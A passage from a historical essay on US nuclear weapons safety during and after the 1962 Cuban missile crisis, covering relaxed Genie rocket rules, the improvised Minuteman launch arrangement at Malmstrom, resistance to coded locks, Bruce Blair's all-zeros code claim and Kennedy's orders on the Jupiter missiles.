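The record of 517 flights without a serious accident is good, but too short to show that the flights were safe. Even if one flight in 170 led to a serious accident, a risk nobody would accept as routine, there would be about a one-in-twenty chance of completing all 517 without one. Whether an accident counted as "serious" was also a command historian's judgement, and Ray allows that over the years some incidents may have come close to being serious accidents. Flying during the alert also carried ordinary dangers. An F-102 disappeared on a flight from Paine Field on 10 November, though McMullen and colleagues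 mention no nuclear weapon aboard.

### How the exceptions ended

None of these exceptions had a calendar date on which it would lapse.

| Rule relaxed | Limit set at the time | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Single use of cartridges | None given | No restoration mentioned |
| Standard trailer parts | Until new parts arrived | No follow-up mentioned |
| Parking distances | "Interim", no date given | No restoration mentioned |
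| Peacetime flying limits | None given | Division still tracing them after the alert |
| Preventive maintenance | None at first, then repair-time limits | Back to normal after the alert |
| Ban on flights with live Genies | None given | Back in force, then relaxed for good in 1964 |

Units may have restored the cartridge and parking rules without a historian recording it. The flight ban returned, and interceptors carrying Genies again had to stay on the ground unless the alert reached DEFCON 1. But ADC now had a successful precedent, and it used the crisis to press for what Ray calls "loosening the safety rules a notch or two".

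Air Defense Command (ADC) wanted alert aircraft to taxi with Genie rockets aboard, to test how fast they would respond to an order to disperse. In April 1963 it got permission, provided that obstacles blocked any unauthorized takeoff. Some bases could not meet this condition, and by the middle of the year ADC was ready to give up taxiing if crews could at least start the engines. It also wanted to inspect alert rockets at dispersal bases every 60 days instead of every 30.

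One of the two larger requests was to ferry Genies between bases in normal conditions, with the motor igniter disconnected. The other was to send up interceptors with armed Genies at DEFCON 3. Ray records that both received final approval in 1964.

This was arguably the proper way to change a safety rule, because ADC had gained experience, several agencies reviewed its case, and the ferry permission included a physical precaution that would prevent an unauthorized launch. But the new experience amounted to a few weeks of flying, and ADC had wanted to fly Genies in peacetime since 1957.

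## Improvised launch arrangements at Minuteman and fighter-bomber units

Air Defense Command put most of its exceptions in writing, but Strategic Air Command (SAC) improvised when it rushed its first Minuteman missiles to alert in the same weeks at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. The two main accounts disagree about how far the improvisation went. The official historian of the Malmstrom missile wing describes a clever workaround for an unfinished launch system, made at the request of SAC's commander. The political scientist Scott Sagan writes that officers gave themselves the ability to launch missiles without authorization, and that a later investigation failed to discover this.

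### Why a launch needed two control centers

The wing at Malmstrom was to have three squadrons of 50 missiles. Each squadron had five underground launch control centers, where a crew of two officers looked after ten missiles in scattered silos. *Building Malmstrom's Minuteman Missile Fields in Central Montana, 1960-1963* (Hallsell, 2021) says that engineers designed the system to require launch commands from two different centers.

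The rule separated the people who had to agree. Two officers in one center might conspire, or one might threaten the other, but they would still need a second pair in another bunker, whom they could neither see nor threaten. In the modern system, crews also monitor the other centers for unauthorized launches and can cancel them, a safeguard that a center with no neighbours lacks. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* quotes Bruce Blair on a 2010 incident in which a center in Wyoming lost contact with 50 missiles for most of an hour. His main concern was that the centers could no longer "detect and cancel any unauthorized launch attempts".

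In 1962 Minuteman's safeguards were new, and the Pentagon and the Air Force had been arguing about them for two years. John Rubel, a senior research official in the Defense Department, sent the Air Force a critical memorandum in November 1960. In his memoir *Doomsday Delayed*, he recalled that the original design would have fired all 50 missiles in a squadron together, and that the Air Force resisted changing it. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara took up the matter in 1961. That summer, a study group under James Fletcher, of the Space General Corporation, examined the missile's safety and whether crews could launch fewer missiles at a time.

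The US Air Force's *Fletcher Committee Report* (1961) concluded that the Defense Department's safety directive was inadequate for highly automated weapons. The committee wanted a separate system, which the enable code is part of, to keep every missile disabled until an order arrived over SAC's main alert network. It also recommended a simple barrier to keep the two officers in each launch control center from seeing each other during a launch, presumably so that each would act on the order and not on the other's example.

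Thirteen months before the crisis, the committee also asked the Air Force to reconsider how it would bring the system into service, because several safeguards "may be inoperative or not effective" at that stage. The committee thought designers could have included all its proposed safety features when they conceived the missile, two or three years earlier. Adding them late risked delaying delivery, and by January 1962 SAC was sending messages about the "schedule impact". The committee expected the main features to be ready for the first wing and the rest for the second, so the first missiles probably reached Montana without some of the agreed protections.

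### One finished center

When the crisis began, only Alpha, a flight of ten silos, was nearly ready. Crews started installing the first missile in the early hours of 21 October, according to Air Force Global Strike Command. SAC accepted the flight on 24 October, before the contractors had finished their tests. An agreement reached that day gave SAC control, at DEFCON 2 or above, of any missile site with even an emergency ability to launch. *Wing I and 564 SMS Chronology* (University of Arkansas Press, 2016) describes the missiles' condition as closer to "emergency combat status than true alert".

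The wing had only one finished control center, so under the two-center rule it could not launch any missile, even on a valid presidential order. Most safeguards delay a valid launch or add a small chance that it fails, but this one ruled it out. In the decision rule set out earlier, d, the added chance that the safeguard blocks the order, rises from 0.02 to 1.

The case for relaxing the rule was still weaker than this suggests, because ten missiles were a small part of SAC's force, about a third of 1 percent of the 2,962 weapons that Norris counted at the peak of the alert. If V shrinks in proportion, the invented crisis figures give an expected harm of 0.01 × 1 × 0.0034, or 0.000034, from keeping the rule and 0.00001 from dropping it. Keeping the rule then has only about three times the expected harm of dropping it, and an untested launch system could easily have raised the risk of accidental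 or unauthorized use by a larger factor.

General Thomas Power, SAC's commander, told the wing's commander, Colonel Burton Andrus, to find out whether the wing could put all ten missiles on alert and to find a way to launch them. Hallsell writes that Andrus's airmen had to "kluge the system". They brought the essential part of a second launch control center's equipment into the first, so a double crew could turn four keys at the same time.

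This kept the number of people who had to agree but removed the distance between them. Four officers in one room can talk each other into a mistake, and one armed intruder can threaten them all. A second crew adds no protection if it always follows the first. The Fletcher committee had not wanted even two officers to see each other.

SAC did worry about an accidental launch. It asked the Air Force's Ballistic Systems Division to evaluate the system immediately, and the system passed. But SAC still ordered crews to close the heavy silo lids, lock them by hand and disconnect the charges that would blow them open. A missile that fired by accident would then explode in its silo in Montana instead of flying to its target. If a real launch order came, maintenance crews would have to reconnect the charges, jump into a waiting truck and "run like hell", a phrase Hallsell takes from the historian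 Michael Dobbs.

So within a few days SAC had given up one safeguard and added another. The locked lids protected against electrical faults and a disloyal control crew, since somebody at the silo had to help with any launch. They also slowed a valid launch and made it extremely dangerous for the people who had to prepare it. Hallsell doesn't say how long the lids stayed locked, which matters a good deal for judging what Sagan alleges.

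### Missiles going on and off alert

Air Force accounts disagree about when the first missile, Alpha 6, went on alert. Hallsell says 3:07 pm on 27 October, Global Strike Command's account implies 26 October, and Wright (2003), in *Malmstrom remembers Cuban missile crisis*, gives 6:16 pm, apparently on 24 October. Hallsell says all ten missiles were on alert five days after the first, but Wright counts only four more in the next four days. Norris, as noted earlier, reports eight operational on 3 November.

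Technical faults may explain some of the disagreement about numbers. According to a list of nuclear mishaps published by the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, which relies on Sagan where details conflict, the wing repeatedly put missiles on alert and took them off again as crews found and corrected errors and defects. The count would then depend on when someone made it. None of the faults caused or threatened an unauthorized launch, according to the same list.

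Faults were likely under these conditions. A specialist in the wing's maintenance squadron recalled that 16-hour days were normal, even on weekends, and the maintenance crew had never seen a live nuclear warhead. Andrus admitted that his people had been nervous. He said that being 99 percent sure of preventing an inadvertent launch was "not good enough when you are looking at the possibility of starting WW III".

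To the crews' credit, they gave up readiness each time they took a missile off alert to fix something. But every repair also required tired people who were still learning the system to do more work on an armed missile.

### What Sagan says the officers did

In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, his published debate with the theorist Kenneth Waltz, Sagan writes that officers at Malmstrom "jerry-rigged" their missiles at the height of the crisis, which gave them "the independent ability to launch missiles immediately". He calls this a serious violation of the Minuteman safety rules. An investigation followed the crisis, and by his account someone altered the evidence so that higher authorities would not learn what the officers had been able to do.

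He made the same charge at a conference shortly before *The Limits of Safety* came out in 1993, as Connor reported in The Independent in *Military 'bypassed JFK' in Cuba crisis*. The allegation is about what officers could have done, although the headline suggests that they defied the president. Neither Sagan nor Hallsell writes that anybody at Malmstrom meant to fire without an order.

According to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, the wing normally stored the launch equipment and codes separately, under guard. When the first missile was ready, no armed guards were free to escort them, so crews kept everything together at the site. The foundation concludes that a single operator could physically have launched an armed missile.

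This is hard to reconcile with Hallsell's account, in which four officers had to turn four keys. Perhaps one person with all the equipment and codes could have done the work of four, or perhaps the summary overstates the danger. Also, while the lids were locked, nobody in the control center could have launched anything "immediately", and a lone operator who tried would have blown up the missile in its silo. Both accounts could be true if SAC unlocked the lids once it trusted the system, or if practice varied between silos.

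Sagan and Hallsell may also be describing partly the same thing. With a second center's equipment inside Alpha's control center, the crew there could launch without consulting any other center, which is one meaning of an "independent ability". If so, part of what Sagan calls a serious violation is what General Power had asked for. That part would still have broken the safety rules, but SAC's commander would have decided on it, rather than the crews acting in secret.

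The remaining parts of the charge are that launch equipment and codes were not kept apart and that evidence was altered. Hallsell mentions neither, nor any investigation. The shortage of guards is an ordinary explanation for the failure to keep equipment and codes apart, much as a shortage of cartridges led the 25th Air Division to drop its single-use rule. Altering evidence is far more serious, because a commander who believes a false report will not know that a safeguard needs to be restored. However, that allegation depends on one scholar's research, which is based partly on interviews.

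### Nuclear-armed fighter-bombers at Incirlik

At Incirlik in Turkey, American crews loaded F-100 fighter-bombers with nuclear weapons during the crisis. Sagan reports in *The Limits of Safety* that a squadron commander later described control over the weapons there as very loose.

Unlike the missiles at Malmstrom, the fighter-bombers had no piece of equipment standing between crews and a launch. Once the bombs were on the aircraft, protection depended mainly on guards, supervision and the pilots themselves. An F-100 normally carried one pilot, which left the same gap in the two-person rule as in single-seat interceptors, and coded locks were still rare. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, most F-100C pilots of the late 1950s and early 1960s were inexperienced 23-year-olds with some 250 to 300 flying hours, and their accident rate was very high. This general description may not fit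 the squadron at Incirlik in October 1962.

The alert in Turkey may also have gone further than NATO's senior commander wanted. General Lauris Norstad had agreed with the British prime minister not to put NATO on alert, to avoid provoking the Soviet Union. According to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, several of his subordinates still ordered DEFCON 3 or something like it at bases in West Germany, Italy, Turkey and Britain. The foundation attributes this largely to General Truman Landon, who commanded the US Air Force in Europe and had started alert procedures on 17 October, five days before Kennedy's speech. Commanders at this level could have bombs loaded onto aircraft before leaders in Washington or at NATO headquarters had considered how the bombs would be protected there.

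The squadron commander's description is valuable because he was criticizing his own unit, which officers rarely gain by doing. But it is a general judgement made long afterwards, possibly influenced by what he later learned about nuclear safety. "Loose" could mean that crews broke specific rules, or that they followed the rules and he still thought them too weak. The Incirlik case is therefore better evidence of poor supervision than of the bypassing of any particular safeguard.

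### Sagan's explanation

In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Sagan explains these events through organization theory rather than blaming reckless officers. He draws particularly on "goal displacement", in which people become fixed on a narrow measure of success and lose sight of what it was meant to serve. SAC could easily count missiles on alert but had no comparable count of safeguards in force. When Andrus reported that Minuteman had entered the war plan, he was answering the question his superiors had asked.

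Units in the field also have different goals from headquarters, and the politics of blame makes this problem worse. After a mishap, senior leaders have reason to blame the operators, because doing so clears the leaders and dismissing an operator is usually easier than changing a dangerous procedure. Operators know this, so they avoid reporting safety problems when they can. Members who are strongly loyal to the organization may also cover up failures to protect its reputation. Headquarters then learns that the missiles are ready but not how the unit made them ready, so it doesn't know what to correct.

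The explanation also covers cases in which no crew improvised. At Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, SAC put nuclear warheads on nine of ten test missiles at the start of the crisis. It then launched the tenth over the Pacific in a previously scheduled test. Sagan complains that nobody in the responsible organizations thought about how Soviet intelligence might interpret a launch from a base on nuclear alert. The people arming missiles and the people testing them could each meet their own goals while together creating a danger that it was neither group's job to prevent.

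The theory only partly explains what happened at Malmstrom. SAC's headquarters had asked for the double-crew arrangement and ordered the safety evaluation and the locked lids, so it knew about the main change. Crews also took defective missiles off alert, which they would not have done if the unit cared only about how many missiles were on alert. The theory better explains the altered evidence, since it predicts that people who fear blame will hide a problem from their superiors.

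### The case for the crews

On a rival reading, the airmen sensibly restored a capability they had been told to provide. Hallsell (2022), in *Missile Crisis spurs untested ICBM usage*, tells the story as a success but admits that nobody was entirely sure the new system would work. Andrus was proud of the result and said he had been in SAC long enough to believe "the weapon system had not yet been invented that professional airmen could not outsmart".

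Several facts support this reading. SAC's commander gave the order when nuclear war looked possible. The rule required a second center, which construction crews had not finished, and the improvised version still needed four officers. The locked lids made up for some of the lost protection. If a crew had refused to improvise, ten missiles would have been unusable until the second center was finished.

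Leaving the missiles off alert was still a real option, and the safest one. SAC would have lost very little striking power, though a general who wanted every missile ready might have disagreed. The choice was also more than a technical matter for one wing. The Joint Chiefs had authorized the interceptor flights with nuclear rockets, but neither Hallsell's account nor Sagan's describes anyone above SAC weighing the risk of launching from one center. Civilian officials had spent much of 1961 pressing for stronger launch safeguards on the same missile.

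The rival reading is a persuasive explanation of the double crew, but a much less persuasive one of what Sagan says happened afterwards. If the officers were only carrying out an order, they had little reason to hide it. They might have altered the record because they were embarrassed about details, such as where they kept the codes, but investigators would still have lost facts they needed.

The wing put its second flight on alert on 11 December, three weeks after SAC left DEFCON 2. A second control center presumably came into service with it, which would have let the wing meet the original rule. Sagan writes that the military changed none of the relevant procedures after the incidents he describes. According to Hallsell, Minuteman's success in the crisis helped persuade McNamara to authorize a force of 1,000 missiles.

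## Military resistance to electronic locks and the all-zeros Minuteman code

In 1962, the crews at Malmstrom had everything they needed on site to fire the first Minuteman missiles. Coded locks can prevent crews from launching on their own, as long as someone elsewhere holds the code. American engineers had prototypes by the early 1960s, but the armed forces took decades to adopt the locks everywhere, and Minuteman crews could launch without an outside code until 1977.

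### A lock for weapons on allied aircraft

Harold Agnew, a senior scientist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, joined the Joint Committee's tour of European bases in late 1960. At one airbase he saw German fighter-bombers armed with American nuclear weapons and guarded by a young American soldier. Agnew asked what the soldier would do if the German pilots ran out and started to take off without permission. The soldier was unsure, so Agnew told him to shoot at the bombs if that happened. *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety* (Burr, 2014) takes the story from a documentary by Sandia National Laboratories, which designs the non-nuclear parts of American weapons.

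Agnew told the story years later and may have embellished it, but it fits the committee's complaints at the time. The State and Defense Departments argued that the United States still had custody because an ally would have to use force to take the weapons, but at this base the only obstacle was one uncertain sentry.

Agnew later brought an early coded lock to a closed hearing in Washington. A switch inside the weapon blocked the arming circuits until two custodians attached a decoder by cable and entered a four-digit code. Neither custodian knew the whole code. The lock would prevent a pilot who took off without permission from detonating the bomb.

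The idea soon won civilian support. In July 1961 the US Department of State's *Atomic Stockpiles* (1961) backed an "interlock" for the weapons and criticized a paper by the Joint Chiefs of Staff on nuclear readiness and safety. A task force under General Earle Partridge judged the safeguards on weapons in American hands adequate and worried mainly that somebody might seize those assigned to allies, according to OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence in Western Europe, 1954-1962, Part II* (2020), a reprint of notes by the National Security Archive. Secretary of State Dean Rusk told Kennedy that the task force had not examined the weapons' security closely enough.

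Kennedy wondered whether American control over the weapons assigned to allies "actually conformed to law". The National Security Archive reports that he and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending nuclear weapons to NATO allies until plans for the locks were under way. The pause gave anyone who wanted more weapons in Europe a reason to accept locks on them.

### Kennedy's order of June 1962

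On 6 June 1962 Kennedy signed National Security Action Memorandum 160, which committed the government to buying locks for all nuclear weapons sent to NATO commands, whether American or allied forces would use them. The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) contains the memorandum and an attached study by Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner.

Wiesner listed four things a lock might do, from easiest to hardest technically. The first was to stop a single "psychotic", and the second was to meet the legal and political requirements of American control. The third was to prevent unauthorized use by American or allied troops "under conditions of high tension or actual military combat". The fourth was to make a weapon useless to an organized group or foreign power that had captured it. Wiesner thought existing safeguards already partly achieved the first aim. The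 fourth would need weapons that destroyed themselves if somebody tried to bypass the lock.

He based the programme on what the best available equipment could do and how quickly the Atomic Energy Commission could install it, rather than on any one of these aims. Aircraft bombs and the warheads of longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical lock that needed a preset number. On bombs that could not easily take one, a mechanical combination lock would cover the arming-plug socket until something better was ready. Custodians would keep the plugs for those bombs, and for short-range missiles and artillery shells, in safes that could destroy their contents.

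Sandia National Laboratories' *A History of Exceptional Service in the National Interest* dates the lock's introduction to 1960, but Wiesner was still describing "development quality hardware" in May 1962. The narrowest of his five options covered only the Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey and the bombs for allied aircraft on quick reaction alert. It would cost $2.9 million and take until June 1963. Kennedy chose the widest option, which added American weapons, those based in Britain and those for naval aircraft on carriers in European waters. It would cost $23.4 million and take until August 1964. Neither option could have been finished by October 1962, when crews in Turkey were loading F-100s with nuclear bombs.

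Notes reprinted in OpEdNews suggest that Washington rejected the narrowest option because it seemed unfair. If so, American units in Europe got locks partly because Washington did not want to single out its allies.

The study also described how to undo the protection. Any level of command could hold the code, including the American custodian beside the weapon. Wiesner assured Kennedy that, "if circumstances demand", the code could be released to the custodian, restoring the readiness of 1962 and its looser control. The lock would then still stop a pilot or a thief, but not a custodian who panicked. This option made the locks easier to accept, but it also let commanders give up much of the locks' benefit in a crisis, when control mattered most.

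Who holds the code therefore matters as much as the lock. General Maxwell Taylor, Kennedy's military adviser, raised this question in May 1962, in a paper that the National Security Archive later published. He wanted the designers to know, among other things, where in the chain of command the code would be held.

### Why the services objected

Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University who has studied the history of electronic locks on nuclear weapons, wrote that the Pentagon feared malfunctions in both the locks and the procedures around them. In *The secret code is 00000000* (2004), he therefore found it unsurprising that somebody might have chosen a code of all zeros.

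Wiesner had considered the danger of rushing new hardware into service. He thought the equipment was simple enough not to make the weapons less reliable, and wrote that this was now generally agreed. How reliable a lock needs to be depends on the risk of misuse compared with the risk of blocking a valid order. With the invented crisis figures used earlier for the decision rule, a lock that prevents all misuse is worth keeping if it blocks fewer than one valid order in 1,000. In peacetime, even an unreliable lock is worth keeping, because a valid order is so much less likely.

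Another objection was that an enemy could destroy the headquarters holding the codes, leaving crews with weapons they could not use. Wiesner answered that the system, in its simplest form, would work anywhere a commander could send a "go" code. A crew that can receive an order to fire can receive the unlocking number with it, so the lock would stop only crews that had no order to carry out.

The answer fails when a commander has authority to fire without a new order, as Eisenhower had already given some commanders. If the code were kept in Washington, they would have permission to use weapons they could not unlock. Giving them the code in advance solves this but removes the protection against a commander who misjudges the situation. So the objection about lost codes was partly an argument about whether officers in the field should be able to start using nuclear weapons on their own. In Feaver's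 terms, a lock makes an arrangement more "assertive" only if the central authorities keep the code.

Some officers also took the locks as an insult. *When your security is too secure* (Bellovin, 2025) describes largely political resistance from senior generals, who thought Kennedy was too young, inexperienced and liberal, and believed his order showed that he distrusted the military. Bellovin thinks they misread the order, and argues that the original worries were about host countries and about Warsaw Pact troops overrunning bases before anyone could use or evacuate the weapons.

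Those were probably the main worries, but the generals had some reason to be suspicious. Wiesner's list of aims included stopping unauthorized use by "our own" forces, and he expected the locks to deter it. Kennedy then chose an option that covered American weapons. General Horace Wade, who served under Thomas Power at SAC, shared the civilians' concern about senior American officers. He later said he used to worry about how many weapons Power controlled and could launch under certain conditions.

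Locks offered more to some parts of the armed forces than to others. Bellovin notes that the Pentagon saw an advantage in locks for battlefield weapons in West Germany. Units near the border needed nuclear weapons close by, but a Soviet advance might overrun them, or a desperate junior officer might fire without permission. Locks let commanders place weapons where it would otherwise have been too dangerous. SAC had little to gain in this way, since its Minuteman silos were deep inside the United States.

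### The forces that waited

*Assuring control of nuclear weapons* (Stein and Feaver, 1987) traces the history of permissive action links (PALs), which developed gradually. In March 1963 the US National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the NATO programme the top rating, but the locks did not suit every weapon.

The Davy Crockett was a small gun that let infantry fire a nuclear charge equal to 10 to 20 tons of TNT. Defense Department officials had hoped to fit it with a lock, but the available ones were too heavy. A lock might have been particularly useful on this weapon because its crews would probably be among the first that an invading army reached. Members of the Joint Committee preferred to move front-line weapons farther back because they feared that commanders facing defeat by a larger conventional force might decide on their own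 to fire them.

Other battlefield weapons went without locks even after suitable ones became available. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger found that several types still had none, and the armed forces took about two more years to finish installing them. Many weapons also kept the mechanical combination locks that Wiesner had proposed as a stopgap. Bellovin's account of the early devices, hosted by Columbia University, describes the first PALs in service as five-digit combination locks. Some weapons still relied on mechanical locks in 1981, and the last of these locks went out of use in 1987.

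The 1962 order covered only weapons for NATO, not SAC's missiles in the United States. The US Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (August 1963) put off a decision about Minuteman until officials had considered a feasibility report. The Navy, whose submarine crews could fire without a message from Washington, was the last service to adopt coded controls throughout its nuclear force, in 1996 or 1997.

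There was a practical case for treating the submarines differently, because codes are harder to send to a submerged vessel than to an airbase, and a submarine's missiles are hard to steal. But neither reason addresses the risk of an unauthorized launch by the submarine's own officers. Minuteman crews had landlines and radios, so the difficulty of reaching them is a much weaker explanation for the delay.

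### Blair's claim about eight zeros

Bruce Blair served in the Air Force from 1972 to 1974. In Montana he was responsible for ten Minuteman II missiles and was a backup for 40 more, according to the National Park Service's *Bruce Blair*. Three decades later he asked Robert McNamara about the locks on these missiles. McNamara said he had personally seen to their installation and considered them essential.

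In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, Blair (2004) recounts telling McNamara that the locks had been installed but "everyone knew the combination". Strategic Air Command had quietly set them to 00000000. The launch checklist required crews to make sure nobody had accidentally dialled any digit other than zero. McNamara replied, "I am shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged," and asked who had authorized it.

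An eight-digit lock has 100 million possible settings, but the Minuteman lock gave no protection against a crew that knew its code was all zeros. Blair thought SAC worried less about an unauthorized launch than about a safeguard interfering with a valid one. By his account, the code stayed at all zeros until 1977.

Press retellings added details that Blair's article does not support. Gizmodo's *For 20 Years the Nuclear Launch Code at US Minuteman Silos Was* (2013) dates the all-zeros code to soon after McNamara left office in 1968, so the zeros would have lasted about nine years by 1977, not the 20 in the title. Even if they had been there since the first missiles went on alert in 1962, they would have lasted only 15. Gizmodo also refers to "all 50" missiles, though Minuteman had grown to 1,000 under McNamara.

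Bellovin objected that Blair had confused the enable code, which is part of the launch system, with a PAL, which sits behind the weapon's own barrier against tampering. Thieves who removed a warhead from its missile would bypass the launch code, but they would still have to defeat the warhead's other safety devices.

The distinction is correct, and Blair's subtitle, about missing "Permissive Action Links", blurs it. But the distinction does not refute his main charge. An enable code is supposed to stop a crew from launching intact missiles without authority, and it cannot do so if the crew already has everything it needs to launch. Bellovin himself wrote in 2025 that the coded switches on missiles in the United States were meant to guard against misbehaviour by launch officers.

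Congress asked the Pentagon about Blair's claim, and Dan Lamothe reported the answer in Foreign Policy in January 2014. As quoted by Commonplace Facts (2020), the Air Force denied that a code of eight zeros had ever been "used to enable" a Minuteman. Blair quotes the same denial with the words "to enable or launch". The official answer also said that the launch control centers do not store the codes for commanding a launch.

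### What the manuals say

In his reply, Blair (2015) backed up his memory by quoting the unclassified Minuteman technical manual as it stood in June 1973. The manual describes a panel with eight small numbered wheels and says that crews should keep all of them at zero "under normal conditions". A photograph in the manual shows them in that position.

A crew member enabled the missiles by turning a triangular switch 45 degrees to the right. The panel then passed a "secure code" to a second panel, which sent the command. The wartime checklist included turning the switch, but it had no mention of an unlock code and no step for changing the numbers on the wheels first. The wheels therefore apparently stayed at zero while crews prepared to fire.

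By March 1978, the normal setting had changed to a row of repeated "P7" symbols, and the checklist now required crews to enter an unlock code before they turned the switch. Blair wrote that this was the first reference to such a code in a series of manuals going back to 1962.

The designations in the manuals' titles show that the 1973 manual is for Minuteman II and the 1978 manual is for Minuteman III. The two models might always have worked differently, so comparing the manuals does not by itself prove that the procedure changed. However, a 1977 SAC history describes a programme to remove the code from the launch control centers and install a new panel, which is strong evidence that it did.

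The documents establish the most important part of Blair's claim, that before the change, crews needed no secret number from a higher headquarters to enable their missiles. They still needed a second center's agreement to launch, but they already had the enable code. This arrangement fell short of the Fletcher committee's 1961 proposal to keep missiles disabled until an order arrived.

The documents do not show who chose the zeros, or why. Blair wrote in 2004 that SAC set the code to zeros to get around the safeguard, but the passages he later published contain no such order. SAC may have replaced a secret code with zeros, or the panels may have arrived with the wheels at zero and nobody ever assigned a real code. Blair's statement that no earlier manual mentioned an unlock code fits the second explanation slightly better. Under either explanation SAC left the lock ineffective for years,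 but only the first involves removing a working safeguard.

McNamara's role is also uncertain. His answer to Blair shows what he believed about 40 years later. The decision on Minuteman locks was still open in August 1963, and Blair cites no later order from McNamara requiring headquarters to hold the code. SAC may have defied him, or he may have approved the equipment without learning how crews would use it. Neither would be surprising, since a defence secretary who asked whether the locks were installed could truthfully have been told that they were.

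### Whether both sides can be literally right

The Air Force's denial and Blair's account can both be true, depending on what it means to "use" a code. No crew has ever fired a Minuteman in war, so no crew has used eight zeros, or any other number, to enable a wartime launch. If the Air Force meant "use" in that sense, its denial would be accurate but almost uninformative.

Another possibility is that the equipment stored a code other than 00000000 and sent it automatically when the wheels were at zero. According to the manual, turning the switch made a "secure code" available, but the passages Blair quotes do not identify that code as 00000000. If the stored code was different, the Air Force could truthfully say that eight zeros was never the enable code, and Blair could truthfully say that crews had to leave the wheels at zero and needed nothing else. SAC's history refers to a "launch enable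 code" inside the center, which fits this reading but doesn't prove it.

Whether a crew knows the code hardly matters for the safety of the missiles if the crew can send it by turning a switch. The denial would matter more if it meant that the centers had never stored enabling codes, because SAC's own history contradicts that. Blair accused the Air Force of giving Congress the later procedure, with a picture of the later panel, and leaving out the 1977 change.

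Blair had an interest in defending his story, but he gave page and paragraph numbers for the manuals, so others can check his claims. His appeal to "thousands of other older launch crew members" is weaker, since he names none of them. It also matters when each crew member served, because a former officer who remembers dialling in a real code after 1977 doesn't contradict Blair.

He also cited an older assurance. In 1962 the Air Force claimed that Minuteman's safety was perfect, but that year's crew checklist included a warning about an alarm that meant roughly half the conditions for a launch had been met. One more error or fault could then start a countdown. This is a good reason to check Air Force assurances before accepting them, but it isn't evidence either way about the code.

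### Rivet Save and the sleeping crew member

The change in 1977 came from a programme called Rivet Save. SAC wanted to save money by employing fewer launch officers, each of whom would have to go on duty more often. To compensate, it planned to let one member of a two-person crew sleep during a shift, which lasted 24 hours when Blair served.

This defeated the purpose of the two-person rule, because a sleeping officer cannot watch a colleague. Placing the keys several metres apart might not have stopped a lone officer either. Bellovin had read that launch officers had found a way for one person to turn both keys, using a string tied to a spoon fastened to one of them. He gives no evidence that anyone attempted a launch, and an actual launch would still have needed a second launch center.

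SAC therefore took the enable code out of the launch control centers (LCCs), which, according to its history, would "eliminate the LCC's independent launch capability". It also installed panels that could enable the missiles only with an unlock code, which higher headquarters would send in the message ordering the launch. Wiesner had described essentially the same procedure for Europe in 1962.

The technical safeguard was thus meant to make up for a looser human one. Blair wrote that crews had already been sleeping on duty and that the Air Force had ignored it. If so, the missiles had lacked both protections for years, because the second officer was sometimes asleep and the code was always available. The new system was therefore a bigger improvement over what crews were actually doing than over the written rules.

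The trade was probably a good one for preventing unauthorized launches. Before it, enough cooperating officers could launch without hearing from their superiors, whereas afterwards even a unanimous crew needed a code it did not have. But the second officer also did things a code cannot do, such as noticing that a colleague had misread a message or was behaving strangely. The part of SAC's history that Blair quotes discusses preventing unauthorized launch while one person sleeps, but not these other uses of a second person.

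Accounts differ on why real codes came into use. Blair had pressed the Air Force to take terrorist attacks on launch control centers seriously, first in letters and later through members of Congress. In 1977 he and Garry Brewer published an article that called for activating the locks. Bellovin credits Blair's warnings for the change, while SAC's historians attribute it to the staffing plan. The SAC history is stronger evidence because its writers completed it within a year or so of the change and had no need to defend themselves against Blair. Outside pressure may still have made the decision easier.

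The staffing explanation also fits what happened in Europe, where locks let commanders place weapons closer to the front. On Minuteman, they let SAC run the force with fewer people. In both cases, the lock gave the military a benefit besides protection against its own officers. Without such a benefit, SAC had left the code at all zeros through the nuclear alert of October 1973, when Blair and his crewmate took out their launch keys and strapped themselves into their chairs.

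## Orders that tightened control during the 1962 crisis

The coded locks Kennedy had ordered for NATO's weapons in June 1962 were not ready by October, so when he began to worry that American crews in Turkey might fire their missiles without asking him, he could only order them not to. Other leaders and commanders also restricted the use of nuclear weapons that month, sometimes on the same day that crews were loading the weapons onto aircraft.

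### The Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy

Turkey agreed in October 1959 to take fifteen Jupiter missiles (Chang and Kornbluh, 1998). According to the National Security Archive, the squadron entered service at Çiğli Air Base in March 1962. Kennedy thought that if he attacked Cuba, the Soviet Union might respond by striking only these missiles. A crew under attack could easily mistake such a strike for the start of a general war.

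On 20 October Kennedy told Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defence, to have the Joint Chiefs of Staff send the bases new instructions. History News Network's *The President Makes Certain that His Orders Have Been Carried Out* quotes the conversation two days later, a few hours before his televised speech, when he asked whether they had been sent. Nitze answered that the Chiefs considered their existing instructions sufficient and thought a new order would compromise those. He added that if the Soviets attacked NATO, the European Defense Plan had to be carried out immediately, "which is nuclear war". Kennedy said this was why he wanted the new order. Nitze protested that nothing could be launched without the president's order and that the crews were thoroughly trained not to fire, but Kennedy told him to "do it again".

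Within an hour General Maxwell Taylor, by then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had sent the message to NATO's supreme commander. Nobody was to fire the Jupiters without the president's specific authorization. If the bases came under attack, nuclear or otherwise, and anyone tried to fire the missiles, the American custodians were to "destroy or make inoperable the weapons". That afternoon Defense Secretary Robert McNamara also warned the Chiefs that "our angry allies" might seize the warheads. His words come from the State Department's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 22*, which a note-taker wrote by hand in 1976, so they may not be exact.

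If Nitze was right, a launch already needed the president's approval, and the message did not change who could fire. But the Chiefs had described two instructions that could conflict. One forbade a launch without the president, and the other called for immediate nuclear war if the Soviet Union attacked. An officer under bombardment might have followed either. Kennedy settled in advance which one to follow, and he gave the custodians a task beyond withholding their key.

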